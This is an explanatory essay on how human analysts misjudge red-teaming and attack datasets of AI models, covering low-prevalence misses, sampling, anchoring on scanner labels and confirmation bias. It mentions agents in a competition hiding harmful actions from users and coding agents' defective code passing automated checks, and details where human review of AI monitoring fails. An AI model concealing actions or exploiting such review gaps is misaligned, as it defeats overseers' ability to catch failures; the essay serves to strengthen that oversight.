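P(evidence if target) / P(evidence if no target) > [(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

When the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 1 at a prevalence of 50% and 99 at a prevalence of 1%. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold at 1% falls back to 1. Reluctance to flag rare events therefore becomes an error when people don't adjust for the harm of missing one. For an analyst, a false alarm may mean a few minutes of rereading, while a miss could leave a dangerous weakness in a released model.

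Researchers disagree about what else contributes to missing rare targets. Searchers may give up too early when they rarely find anything, or press the "nothing here" button out of habit. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* disputes the first explanation when the display is moving. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence, and attributed most misses to drifting attention. If they are right, an analyst might benefit more from shorter sessions than from a reminder to be suspicious.

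Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect in experiments that told people after every item whether they were right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that nothing was there, which probably strengthens the habit of saying so. In some classification tasks without feedback, however, people widen the category as clear examples become rare and start including borderline ones. Analysts seldom get immediate feedback, so someone reading a dataset with few serious failures might start counting mild rudeness as harmful instead of missing more of the serious cases.

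### What has reduced the number of misses

Laboratory attempts to reduce misses of rare targets have mostly failed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including pairing searchers and forcing them to slow down. Only one improved detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. It inserted short bursts of trials with many targets and feedback between longer periods with few targets and no feedback.

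A related experiment gave airport security staff five sets of X-rayed bags, with many weapons in the fourth set and few in the others. The staff detected weapons better in the fourth set and kept that improvement in the fifth, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that larger rewards for finding rare targets also helped people detect them.

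Adding more readers helps only if the rule for combining their judgements is right. The students who missed 51% of cancerous cells did slightly worse when Epping and colleagues took a majority vote. If each reader independently notices a target with probability *q*, a majority of three notices it with probability:

q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

If three readers each have an independent 30% chance of noticing a weakness, a majority of them will notice it only 22% of the time. If one flag is enough to trigger a second look, the chance of finding it rises to 66% (1 − 0.7³), but this also produces more false alarms. A team that drops every weakness noticed by only one member could therefore discard the failures that are hardest to see.

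Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labeling platform, where 20% of the cells to be labeled were cancerous. When participants gave yes-or-no answers and received feedback on a separate set of images, also 20% cancerous, their combined labels missed 28% of cancerous cells. Asking for probabilities instead and correcting them statistically reduced the miss rate to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. The correction relied on images whose true labels were known. An analysis team could adapt it by mixing in transcripts that experts had already judged, but it would only correct for errors on failures like those the experts had found.

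### How reading transcripts differs from searching images

Rare failures are probably harder to find in text than rare weapons are in airport X-rays. An analyst may be looking for a kind of failure that nobody has described, whereas airport staff know what a gun looks like. Staff can also take in an X-ray in seconds, but a harmful sentence may be deep in a long conversation.

A text search can find every transcript containing a particular phrase, however rare the phrase is. This helps only when the analyst can guess the wording. A search for "explosive" will not find a response that explains how to make one using only chemical names.

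Some evidence comes from text. In an experiment with 300 simulated work emails per person, attacks were more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the messages than when they were more common. In user studies from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who read step-by-step records of an AI agent's work missed small errors with large consequences. A redesigned interface helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

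An analyst who opens only labeled successes may have the opposite problem and accept too many false ones, particularly when the labels came from an unreliable judge. Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes a baggage experiment with a similar effect, in which people reported more targets that weren't there when 98% of searches contained a target.

### Types that never reach the reader

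An analyst cannot notice a type of failure that is missing from the sample. If a type makes up 1% of successes, the chance that a random sample of 200 successes contains no examples of it is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. In the dataset of 3,000 successes, the analyst would then miss all 30 examples of that type.

When there are many rare types, a sample will almost certainly miss some. If there are 20 types at 1% each, a sample of 200 will miss between two and three of them on average, and the chance that it includes all 20 is only about 6%.

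If a reader finds no example of a type in 200 random transcripts, and would have recognized every example, the upper limit on that type's share is about 3/200, or 1.5%. If readers miss 30% of examples, as the radiologists did in the clinic, the upper limit rises to about 2.1%, and the chance of finding no example of a type that makes up 1% of transcripts rises from 13% to about 25%.

People now read only a tiny share of some collections. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes monitoring of AI agents at Anthropic, where automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and people review about 50. Those agents were doing ordinary work and were not under attack, but the same arithmetic applies to red-teaming data. If the 50 were a random sample, reviewers would have a 61% chance of missing a problem present in 1,000 of that week's flagged transcripts. If they instead took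 the 50 with the highest severity scores, they would never see a problem that always scored low.

### Failures with no visible sign

Analysts often look for transcripts in which something obviously went wrong. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied how many failures this approach might miss in ordinary use. They had Claude Opus 4.6 label the failures in a random sample of 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT, an older model, from 2023 and 2024. They called a failure visible if the user reacted to it, for example by complaining or correcting the chatbot, and invisible otherwise.

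The model found failures in 62,557 conversations. It classified 79% of these as invisible, 12% as visible and 9% as a mixture. In some invisible failures, the chatbot confidently gave false information and the user accepted it. In others, it gave a plausible answer to a different question from the one the user asked.

The 79% figure partly reflects the type of conversation. In 63% of the sample, the user sent only one message, so no later message could contain a complaint. Among longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. In the most common category, users stopped writing without a resolution, and some of them may have been satisfied.

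The labels are also less certain than the reported agreement suggests. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of failure labels when both used the same summary of features that AI models had already tagged, but on 86% when they used the conversations themselves. Two models can also agree on a wrong label, for example if neither knows enough to catch a factual error.

Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer 2,000 of the original single-message requests to see whether the problem persisted. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were invisible. But no user replied to the new answers, so almost any failure would count as invisible under their definition.

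They excluded conversations tagged as adversarial, including most jailbreak attempts, so their percentages do not apply to attack datasets. Attackers look for failures, so they are more likely than ordinary users to notice one. But an attacker who asks for insecure code may miss a subtle flaw in the reply and record the attempt as unsuccessful. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, most scenarios required the agent to hide the harmful action from the user, so an analyst who read only the agent's replies would find nothing wrong.

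A controlled experiment with programmers shows that people easily accept faulty work that looks finished. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete Python tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automated checks. Participants had been warned that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

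These defects affected a third of the tasks, so low prevalence alone cannot explain the misses. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not. The difference suggests that an analyst's confidence after a quick read is poor evidence that a transcript is harmless. It does not prove that slower reading would have helped, because finding and fixing a defect takes time.

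### The case for reading the most severe transcripts first

Analysts have a good reason to start with the worst cases. If a model gives usable instructions for a biological weapon once, its developers need to know immediately, even if the failure is rare. A random sample would probably leave that transcript out.

Frequency can also be a poor guide to total harm. In the example of 3,000 successes, suppose each of the 300 shocking ones would do 100 times as much damage as each of the others. The shocking type would then account for about 92% of the potential harm despite being only 10% of the cases, so an analyst who gave it 60% of their attention would be giving it too little.

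This argument justifies using a severity ranking to decide what to fix first, but not to estimate how common each failure is. To estimate frequency, the analyst needs a random sample, or a stratified sample drawn separately from each category and weighted to correct for different sampling rates.

A severity ranking is also only as accurate as the scores behind it. A response containing graphic threats may score higher than a calm, technical answer with one correct and dangerous detail. If the human or automated scorer misses that detail, the most serious transcript in the dataset could rank near the bottom.

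## Anchoring: first examples, first views and machine-suggested labels

A severity ranking determines which transcript an analyst reads first and how many of each type they read. That first transcript can act as an anchor, as can a success rate in an earlier report, the first chart in a tutorial, or a label from a scanner. Experiments show that numbers and suggested labels strongly influence judgments, while early examples and views have a weaker, less consistent effect.

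### The wheel experiment and the anchoring index

In the classic experiment, from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), participants spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They first judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among participants who got 10 and 45% among those who got 65, although the number had nothing to do with the answer.

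In 1995, Jacowitz and Kahneman published a way to measure such effects. One group gives estimates without any anchor. Other participants see an anchor at the 15th or 85th percentile of those estimates, so both anchors are numbers that some people would have guessed unprompted. The anchoring index is then:

anchoring index = (median estimate with high anchor − median estimate with low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

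An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and an index of 1 means estimates moved as far as the anchors did. For the wheel experiment, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or 0.36.

In a hypothetical attack dataset, the true attack success rate is 5%. Before reading the same random transcripts, one group of analysts considers whether the rate is above or below 1%, and another considers whether it is above or below 21%. Their median estimates are 4% and 9%, so the anchoring index is (9 − 4) / (21 − 1), or 0.25. If the dataset had 40,000 attempts, these estimates would correspond to 1,600 and 3,600 successes.

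A simple model treats each estimate as a weighted average:

estimate = *w* × anchor + (1 − *w*) × estimate without an anchor

If *w* is 0.25 and analysts would have said 5% without an anchor, the model gives exactly 4% and 9%. The index equals *w* because subtracting one median from the other cancels out the unanchored estimate. The model also implies that more distant anchors cause larger errors. When the true rate is close to zero, an anchor can be far too high but only slightly too low, so anchoring errors will tend to exaggerate the tested AI model's weakness.

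Even correct figures can anchor analysts. The 2026 competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied had a success rate of 3.2% per conversation and 12.8% per submitted conversation. With *w* at 0.25, analysts who had seen the higher figure would give estimates 2.4 percentage points higher than those who had seen the lower one. An earlier result can reasonably have some influence if it concerns a similar model and a similar definition of success, so the index measures error only when the anchor is irrelevant.

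### Why estimates stay near the anchor

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor, move towards a more plausible value, and stop too soon. The psychologists Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler instead proposed selective recall, in which comparing a quantity with an anchor brings to mind facts that fit the anchor, and people base their estimate on those facts. An analyst who wonders whether a success rate is above 21% might think of successful attacks and forget the refusals.

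Selective recall alone does not easily explain why absurd anchors work. In 1984, George Quattrone and colleagues asked people whether the average temperature in San Francisco was above or below 558 degrees, and found that such extreme anchors influenced estimates as much as plausible ones. People have no memories of a city that hot to recall, but they might adjust downwards from 558 and stop at the highest temperature they find believable.

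A third explanation is that anchoring is a rational way to save effort. *Using Resource-Rational Analysis to Understand Cognitive Biases in Interactive Data Visualizations* (Wesslen, Markant and colleagues, 2020) describes a model by Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths in which each adjustment away from the anchor takes time, and a person should stop when the expected improvement no longer justifies the time. The model predicts the most anchoring when the penalty for taking time is high and there is no penalty for errors. Lieder and colleagues tested this by having online workers estimate bus arrival times under four combinations of time and error penalties, and the amount of anchoring varied with the penalties. Rewards for accuracy reduced anchoring, although earlier experiments had found that such rewards do not eliminate it.

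Analysts who have thousands of transcripts to read and get little feedback on their mistakes are in roughly the situation where this model predicts the most anchoring. If the model is right, more time and clearer consequences for errors should help. If selective recall is the main cause, deliberately looking for evidence that the anchor is wrong should work better. Both processes could operate in the same person.

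### First views of a dataset

Alves et al. (2023) point out in *Studying the resiliency of the anchoring bias to locus of control* that researchers have found numerical anchoring in visual analytics several times. Anchoring on a view is a different effect, in which people rely too heavily on one display out of several.

Cho, Wesslen and colleagues (2017), in *The Anchoring Effect in Decision-Making with Visual Analytics*, tested both kinds of anchor on 81 people, mostly students. Participants estimated how many protests took place in California during two weeks of November 2016, using a system that extracted events from Twitter posts and displayed them on a map, a calendar and other views. The researchers first asked each participant whether the number was higher or lower than either 8 or 152. Participants then explored the data for about 25 minutes.

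The average final estimate was 21.1 for people who had seen the low anchor and 52.7 for those who had seen the high one. Calculated from these means instead of medians, the anchoring index is 31.6 / 144, or 0.22. So the anchor still had an effect after 25 minutes of work with relevant evidence. This task is closer to an analyst's work than answering a trivia question is, although participants were looking for events in noisy posts rather than judging whether attacks had succeeded.

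The researchers tried to anchor people on a view by giving them a training video that started from either the map or the calendar. People trained on the map spent more time using it, while those trained on the calendar showed no clear preference. The choice of video had no statistically significant effect on the final estimates, but the reported result was almost exactly at the significance threshold, so the experiment is weak evidence that the starting view doesn't matter.

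A later experiment, reported in *Anchored in a Data Storm* (Wesslen, Santhanam and colleagues, 2018), used a task with right and wrong answers. The 94 participants, most of them master's students, judged whether each of eight Twitter news accounts was a real news outlet or a suspected source of misinformation. They used a system whose two main views showed the accounts' social networks and the emotional and moral language of their posts. Other views showed the posts themselves and the people and places mentioned.

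All participants watched a general introduction. Some then watched a second video that worked through an example using one or both main views. Most also received written cues, for example that real news accounts tend to show less anger and fear. The experiment ran in two rounds, with random assignment within each.

| Round | Views in the example video | Written cues | Accuracy | Confidence | Average minutes |
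|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No video | None | 73% | 75% | 31.7 |
| 1 | Language, then network | Both views | 72% | 82% | 25.5 |
| 1 | Network, then language | Both views | 70% | 82% | 26.3 |
| 2 | No video | Both views | 69% | 74% | 26.4 |
| 2 | Language only | Language | 67% | 84% | 27.2 |
| 2 | Network only | Network | 61% | 77% | 26.1 |

The example videos made people more confident without making them more accurate. Written cues without a video did not appear to raise confidence. If we treat the confidence ratings as estimated chances of being right, people who received neither a video nor cues were overconfident by less than two percentage points, and those who saw a video about a single view by about 16 points.

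Accuracy was lowest in the group trained only on the network view, and an analysis of the second round found weak evidence that both single-view videos reduced accuracy. When the researchers combined the two rounds, none of the training conditions had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The published version of the study, *Investigating Effects of Visual Anchors on Decision-Making about Misinformation* (2019), also reports that the order of the two views in the video made little difference. If the training did reduce accuracy, it was probably because some videos left out a view.

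The training also changed what people looked at. Participants who had neither a video nor cues rated the original posts their most important source, at 6.1 on a seven-point scale. People who had seen a video rated the posts 4.8 or below in the first round. Analysts who learn to explore an attack dataset through charts might similarly read fewer transcripts.

This could matter most in unusual cases. One of the eight accounts belonged to a real news magazine, but its only network connection was to a suspicious account, and its language did not fully match the cues. Only 36% of participants in the first round and 26% in the second judged it correctly, and groups that had not seen an example video did better on it. Similarly, if a tutorial taught analysts to recognize harmful responses by their emotional language, they could misjudge a calm but dangerous response in an attack dataset.

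More time might have helped, but the evidence is only a correlation. One cluster of participants explored for almost 10 minutes before their first decision and judged 83% of accounts correctly. They worked for 36 minutes on average, compared with 27 minutes for all participants. They were also the most motivated, which could explain both their patience and their accuracy.

### Labels suggested by a model

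A scanner's label is a particularly direct anchor because it is a suggested answer to the exact question the analyst must decide. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this effect in an experiment with 410 online workers and more than 7,000 annotations. The experiment was preregistered, meaning that they recorded their plans before collecting the data.

The main task used 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Workers chose from 20 labels, such as mistrust of vaccines or stress during the pandemic, and could apply several to one quote. Five people annotated each quote, and the researchers kept a label if at least three chose it. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw labels from GPT-4, presented as suggested tags, as suggested tags from AI, or as choices already highlighted.

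Without suggestions, workers chose 40% of GPT-4's labels by majority. With suggestions, they chose between 81% and 87%, depending on the presentation. Telling workers that the labels came from AI did not prevent the effect. When the suggestions were highlighted in advance, the five workers unanimously chose 38% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 8% when they saw no suggestions.

Workers who saw suggestions took longer, averaging between 66 and 79 seconds per quote compared with 54 seconds for those who didn't, partly because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. But they reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the workers without suggestions, so carelessness alone probably doesn't explain why they accepted so many labels.

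The suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude from the data. "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest personal motivation for vaccination without suggestions, with 4 cases in the 200 quotes, but it rose to 19 and tied for second place with them. In an attack dataset, the same effect could make a minor attack technique look like a leading cause of failure.

Schroeder and colleagues then used the workers' labels to grade the model. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are in the reference set) and recall (the share of the reference labels that the model found):

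F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Averaged over the 20 labels, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from workers who had seen no suggestions and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. When the researchers tested Llama 3.1 in the same way, its score rose from 0.44 to 0.79, although neither model's output had changed.

Suppose a scanner labels 100 transcripts as successful attacks. Reviewers who have not seen its labels find 80 successes, 40 of which the scanner also found. Measured against their labels, the scanner's precision is 40%, its recall is 50%, and its F1 score is 0.44. Other reviewers see the scanner's labels first, accept 80 of them and add 10 successes of their own. Measured against this second set, precision is 80%, recall is 89%, and the F1 score is 0.84. A team that validated its scanner the second way would report good performance because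 the reviewers had accepted most of the scanner's labels.

The experiment does not show that the suggestions made the labels worse, because the task was subjective, the unassisted workers often disagreed, and the researchers had no independent set of correct answers. GPT-4's suggestions may have included some things that people overlooked. The model's F1 score of 0.79 can't show whether they did, because the suggestions had influenced the labels used to grade it.

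### Why agreement stops being evidence

Teams often treat agreement between reviewers as a sign that a label is correct. This works when reviewers make mistakes independently, but a shared suggestion can lead them all to make the same mistake.

Suppose each reviewer, working alone, judges 80% of transcripts correctly, and a scanner has labeled one transcript as a success. Three independent reviewers will all agree with the label 51% of the time if it is right (0.8³) and 0.8% of the time if it is wrong (0.2³), so unanimous agreement multiplies the odds that the label is right by 64.

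Now suppose each reviewer sees the label and has a 60% chance of accepting it without checking. A reviewer will endorse a correct label 92% of the time and a wrong one 68% of the time. Three reviewers will all endorse a correct label 78% of the time and a wrong one 31% of the time. Unanimous endorsement is therefore much more common, but it multiplies the odds that the label is correct by only 2.5.

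*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism of earlier studies that used agreement to show that machine suggestions produce good data. It also cites evidence that errors are more systematic when people review suggestions and more random when they work alone. Systematic errors are more dangerous because they can create false patterns.

### Lists of topics suggested by a model

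Anchoring can begin before anyone labels a transcript if a model proposes the categories. *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) studied four policy experts analysing interviews about AI policy in India. In the first stage, two experts developed a list of topics without help, while the other two started from 22 topics that GPT-4 had generated.

The two unaided experts separately found 14 and 21 topics, which they combined into a list of 27. The two who saw GPT-4's topics found 14 and 12 and agreed on a list of 12. They mostly merged or deleted the model's topics and rarely added new ones. All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20 topics, five of which did not appear in GPT-4's list in any form.

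Most of the missing topics were rare, but civil society advocacy accounted for 16% of the topic assignments in the first set of interviews. The experts also strongly defended including policing and surveillance, although that topic was a small part of the material. With only two experts in each group, differences between individuals could explain much of the gap in list length. Still, an analyst who starts with a scanner's list of attack types could easily tidy the list without asking what it leaves out.

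In the second stage, each expert used the 20 agreed topics to label one interview without suggestions and another with GPT-4's suggestions. Their agreement with GPT-4, measured by the two-person version of kappa, averaged 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them. The experts also worked faster with suggestions, at 225 words per minute compared with 96, excluding one expert who was slowed by interruptions.

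Choi and colleagues report an extremely small p-value for the rise in agreement, but their test treated paragraphs as independent evidence even though they came from only four people. Agreement was higher with suggestions for every expert, but by 55 percentage points for one and less than 3 for another. Each expert also worked on different interviews in the two conditions. The study therefore supports the claim that experts can anchor on suggestions, but it does not reliably estimate how much they usually do.

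### Who corrects a wrong suggestion

Beck and colleagues used a task with known answers so they could count mistakes. They asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each person saw ten figures that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had written them to control the errors. They measured performance on the last seven figures, four of which were wrong.

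Participants corrected 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% when noticing the error required understanding the definitions in the instructions. Mistakes in attack labels are often of this last kind, because whether a response counts as a success depends on a policy or a scoring rule. A majority vote would not catch these mistakes, just as it does not catch rare failures that most readers miss.

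People with more negative attitudes towards AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues measured these attitudes a week before the task to keep the survey from influencing it, but they had scores for fewer than half of the participants. They also could not assign attitudes at random, so another trait might explain the difference. Telling analysts to be suspicious might not have the same effect.

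Some participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to mark it as wrong. The extra work led people to reject fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Overall accuracy hardly changed. A review tool that accepts a scanner's label with one click but requires a written reason for rejecting it would probably make reviewers accept more of the scanner's mistakes. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no clear difference.

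The experiment also tested the effect of first examples by making the first three suggestions all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the rest. This had no meaningful effect on how they handled the other seven. People may have judged each table afresh, or their existing views of AI may have been too strong for three examples to change. The question remains open, because Beck and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people relied more on a system when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses.

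None of these experiments tested whether the first transcript an analyst reads affects how they define a type of attack, as in the earlier example of the analyst who filed mixed attacks under translation. In that example, the first case shaped the category rather than the analyst's trust in a tool. This effect is plausible but has less direct support than anchoring on numbers or labels.

### Whether experts resist better

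Experts are susceptible to anchoring too. Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors and Patients*, found large anchoring effects when doctors estimated risks. Making the doctors accountable for their judgements didn't reduce the effects, which fits poorly with the theory that people anchor to save effort when errors have little consequence.

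But the doctors' choices of treatment did not differ between the high and low anchors. Likewise, a team might make the same decision about fixing a weakness whether it thinks the attack success rate is 4% or 9%. The error would matter more in a published claim about how common the weakness is, or in a comparison with another model.

The policy experts studied by Choi and colleagues seem to have been influenced about as much as the online workers studied by Schroeder and colleagues. Calculated from the average precision and recall that Choi and colleagues report, GPT-4's F1 score would be about 0.50 against the experts' unaided labels and 0.75 against their assisted ones. That is close to the rise from 0.47 to 0.79 among the online workers. The tasks and scoring methods differed, so the similarity may be a coincidence, and neither study compared experts and novices on the same material.

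Expertise probably helps most when spotting an error takes specialist knowledge, as when a scanner labels unworkable drug-making instructions as harmful. On subjective questions, such as whether an insult is severe, experts may accept the scanner's label as readily as anyone else.

### What suggestions help people find

Reviewers who never see a model's labels will miss things that those labels could have helped them find. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes how the language-learning company Duolingo labeled short texts in many languages by what they implied about the speaker, such as being a parent or a vegetarian. Its human annotators had worked through batches of more than 10,000 texts. When the researchers compared a sample of the original labels with later, more careful ones, they found that the annotators were usually right when they applied a label (precision was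 above 0.9 for eight of the nine labels) but often failed to apply it where it belonged (recall was often only about 0.5).

A language model found some of the missed cases. One was an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggests the speaker is vegetarian. Labels like this are rare, so the misses fit the low-prevalence effect. A scanner could help an analyst in the same way by pointing out a rare type of failure.

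The recall figures probably exaggerate how much people miss in ordinary work. The researchers chose about two texts on which the model and the original annotators disagreed for every one on which they agreed. They had also revised the labeling rules, so some apparent omissions were correct under the old rules. The model also made errors, such as labeling a speaker as a parent because the text mentioned somebody's mother.

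To limit anchoring, Gao and colleagues showed annotators model outputs only after they had made their own judgements. A senior expert then reviewed some of the disagreements and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. Like blind labeling, this order preserves an independent human judgement, but it still lets the model catch omissions. Reviewing only disagreements would overlook any failure that both the annotator and the model missed, so the expert also checked some labels at random.

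## Confirmation bias: how analysts form and test a claimed weakness

After reading a few striking transcripts or seeing a scanner's label, an analyst usually has a hypothesis about the model. Confirmation bias can then affect the analysis in three separate ways. In biased search, the analyst looks mainly where supporting cases are likely to be. In biased interpretation, the analyst takes ambiguous evidence as support. In failure to revise, the analyst finds and understands contrary evidence but holds the belief about as strongly as before. These problems need different remedies. For example, a fairer sample corrects biased search but not biased interpretation.

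### The positive test strategy

In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) argued that much of what psychologists had called confirmation bias comes from a general habit they named the positive test strategy. People test a hypothesis by examining cases where they expect to find the property of interest, or cases they already know have it. An analyst who suspects that translation requests get past a model's safeguards might read translation attempts to see whether they succeeded, or successes to see whether they involved translation.

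The classic demonstration is a task that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. The experimenter has a rule in mind for sets of three numbers and tells participants that 2, 4, 6 fits it. Participants try to work out the rule by proposing other sets and hearing whether each one fits. Someone who suspects "numbers increasing by two" will typically propose sets such as 6, 8, 10, hear "yes" every time, and grow confident. But the rule is "increasing numbers", and participants can discover this only by proposing a set that breaks their own rule, such as 2, 4, 7.

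Wason designed the task so that positive tests would mislead people. The true rule covered every set that fitted the participants' rule, plus many more. If the true rule had been narrower than theirs, such as "consecutive even numbers", only positive tests could have revealed the mistake. The set 1, 3, 5 would have got an unexpected "no", whereas any set that didn't increase by two would have got the "no" that participants expected.

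Suppose an analyst suspects that a model is weak against requests to translate from French. If the model is equally weak against requests to translate from any language, the claim is too narrow, but reading only French attempts will never show this. If the model is weak only when the French text is about chemistry, the claim is too broad, and the analyst will soon have to narrow it because many French attempts on other subjects will have failed.

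### When positive tests are sound

Klayman and Ha worked out which kind of test is more likely to expose a wrong hypothesis. Let *t* be the share of all cases that have the property, and *h* the share that fit the hypothesis. A positive test exposes an error when a case fits the hypothesis but lacks the property, which happens with probability *z*₊. A negative test exposes one when a case outside the hypothesis has the property, which happens with probability *z*₋. The two are related:

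*z*₊ = 1 − *t*/*h* + *z*₋ × (1 − *h*)/*h*

If the hypothesis covers about as many cases as the property does, so that *h* = *t*, this simplifies to:

*z*₊ = *z*₋ × (1 − *t*)/*t*

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 attempts succeed, and a hypothesis predicts success for 1,000 attempts, of which 500 succeed. Checking one of those 1,000 attempts (a positive test) has a 50% chance of exposing an error in the hypothesis. Checking one of the other 9,000 (a negative test) has a 5.6% chance, because only 500 of them succeed. Positive tests are nine times as likely to expose an error here, and they are generally better when the predicted property is rare and the hypothesis covers about as many cases as have it. Successful attacks are often rare, so an analyst with a specific hypothesis may do well to start with the attempts it covers.

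The calculation assumes that every label is correct. Klayman and Ha show that the main conclusion still holds when some labels are wrong, although one contrary case then weakens a hypothesis rather than refuting it. This applies to attack datasets, where raters often disagree about whether an attack succeeded.

Positive tests also reveal only one kind of error. A university that follows up the students it admitted will learn which of them failed, but not which rejected applicants would have done well. It may keep tightening its criteria without noticing the good applicants it turns away. Similarly, a team that checks only the transcripts its scanner flagged can correct false alarms but learns nothing about the failures the scanner missed, which are often the more serious errors in safety work.

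### Four counts behind one claim

Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 attempts, of which 1,000 succeeded. Of the successes, 400 are in languages other than English, as are 3,600 of the 9,000 failures. Attempts in other languages therefore succeeded 10% of the time, the same rate as attempts in English. An analyst who reads only the successes could mistake the 400 for evidence of a weakness, especially if they already suspect that the developers tested their safeguards mostly in English.

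| Language of the attempt | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not English | 400 | 3,600 | 10% |
| English | 600 | 5,400 | 10% |

The success rate is 10% either way. By reading only successes, the analyst has invented a weakness that the counts do not support. The likelihood ratio expresses the same result:

P(not English if success) / P(not English if failure) = (400/1,000) / (3,600/9,000) = 0.4/0.4 = 1

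The odds that an attempt succeeded are 1 to 9 both before and after the analyst learns its language, so the language is not diagnostic. The analyst would not discover the mistake by reading more successes, which would only give a more precise estimate of the share of successes in that language. The same 400 successes could support opposite conclusions, depending on the share of failures in that language.

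| Share of failures not in English | Success rate, not English | Success rate, English | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 7% | 4 |
| 40% | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| 80% | 5% | 25% | 0.5 |

In the last row, attempts in English are five times as likely to succeed as the others, but an analyst who read only the successes would see the same transcripts.

Software can identify the language of all 9,000 failures. For a feature that only a reader can judge, such as flattery, a random sample of failures would usually be enough. If 80 of 200 sampled failures had the feature, the analyst could estimate that 40% of all failures have it, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. If 40% of successes also had it, the likelihood ratio would probably be between 0.85 and 1.2, which rules out a large effect.

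Laboratory research suggests that people neglect some of the four counts even when they can see all of them. Klayman and Ha review experiments in which participants judged whether seeding clouds causes rain, using records of individual days. Days with both seeding and rain influenced judgements most, followed by seeding without rain, rain without seeding, and days with neither. In two experiments that let participants save records for later, 32 of 40 saving patterns left out days with neither seeding nor rain.

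An analyst who filters for successes has even less evidence, because the filter also removes failed attempts where the suspected cause was present, the equivalent of seeding without rain. Participants in such experiments made better judgements when they saw totals rather than individual cases in sequence. A table of counts may therefore help an analyst more than reading more cases. However, the participants had simple records with the categories already defined.

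It may also help to describe what the failed attacks have in common. In a variation on Wason's task, the experimenters called sets that fitted the rule "DAX" and all other sets "MED", and far more participants found the rule. Participants proposed even fewer sets that they expected to break their rule, but they treated DAX and MED as two hypotheses and ran positive tests on both. If the analyst in the example had tried to describe the failed attacks too, they would probably have noticed that many were in other languages.

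### How often hypotheses about failures are right

People who debug image models also form hypotheses from selected errors. They can use slice discovery algorithms to group similar inputs on which a model often fails, and then describe what each group has in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such descriptions are correct.

Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning looked at photos in which a model had often failed to detect an object, such as a train or a giraffe. Each student saw 12 groups of 20 photos, with the model's errors marked, and wrote one hypothesis per group. The researchers gathered new photos that matched each hypothesis. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on those photos was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that object in general.

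They found enough matching photos to test 136 of the 180 hypotheses, and 70 of those (51%) were correct. The share correct was 35% when the groups were random samples of errors, 49% with an algorithm called PlaneSpot, and 73% with one called Domino. Only the difference between Domino and the random samples was statistically significant.

The students also marked the photos that fitted their hypothesis. For groups the algorithms had chosen, a better fit did not predict a correct hypothesis. The correlation between the number of matching photos and the size of the drop in accuracy was 0.08. Hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses about those groups.

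Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the algorithms look for errors. If a model handles most photos of broccoli on pizza well, an algorithm may still collect the few that the model gets wrong, and "broccoli on pizza" will describe all of them. The analyst with 400 successes in other languages made the same mistake, since a description can fit every selected case without distinguishing those cases from the rest.

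Readers also saw different patterns in the same group. Three students looked at each group, and for the groups from the algorithms, all three gave equivalent hypotheses only 25% of the time and three different hypotheses 30% of the time. Readers might disagree even more about transcripts, because a long conversation has a topic, a tone, a language and a sequence of tactics, any of which could seem to explain why the attack worked.

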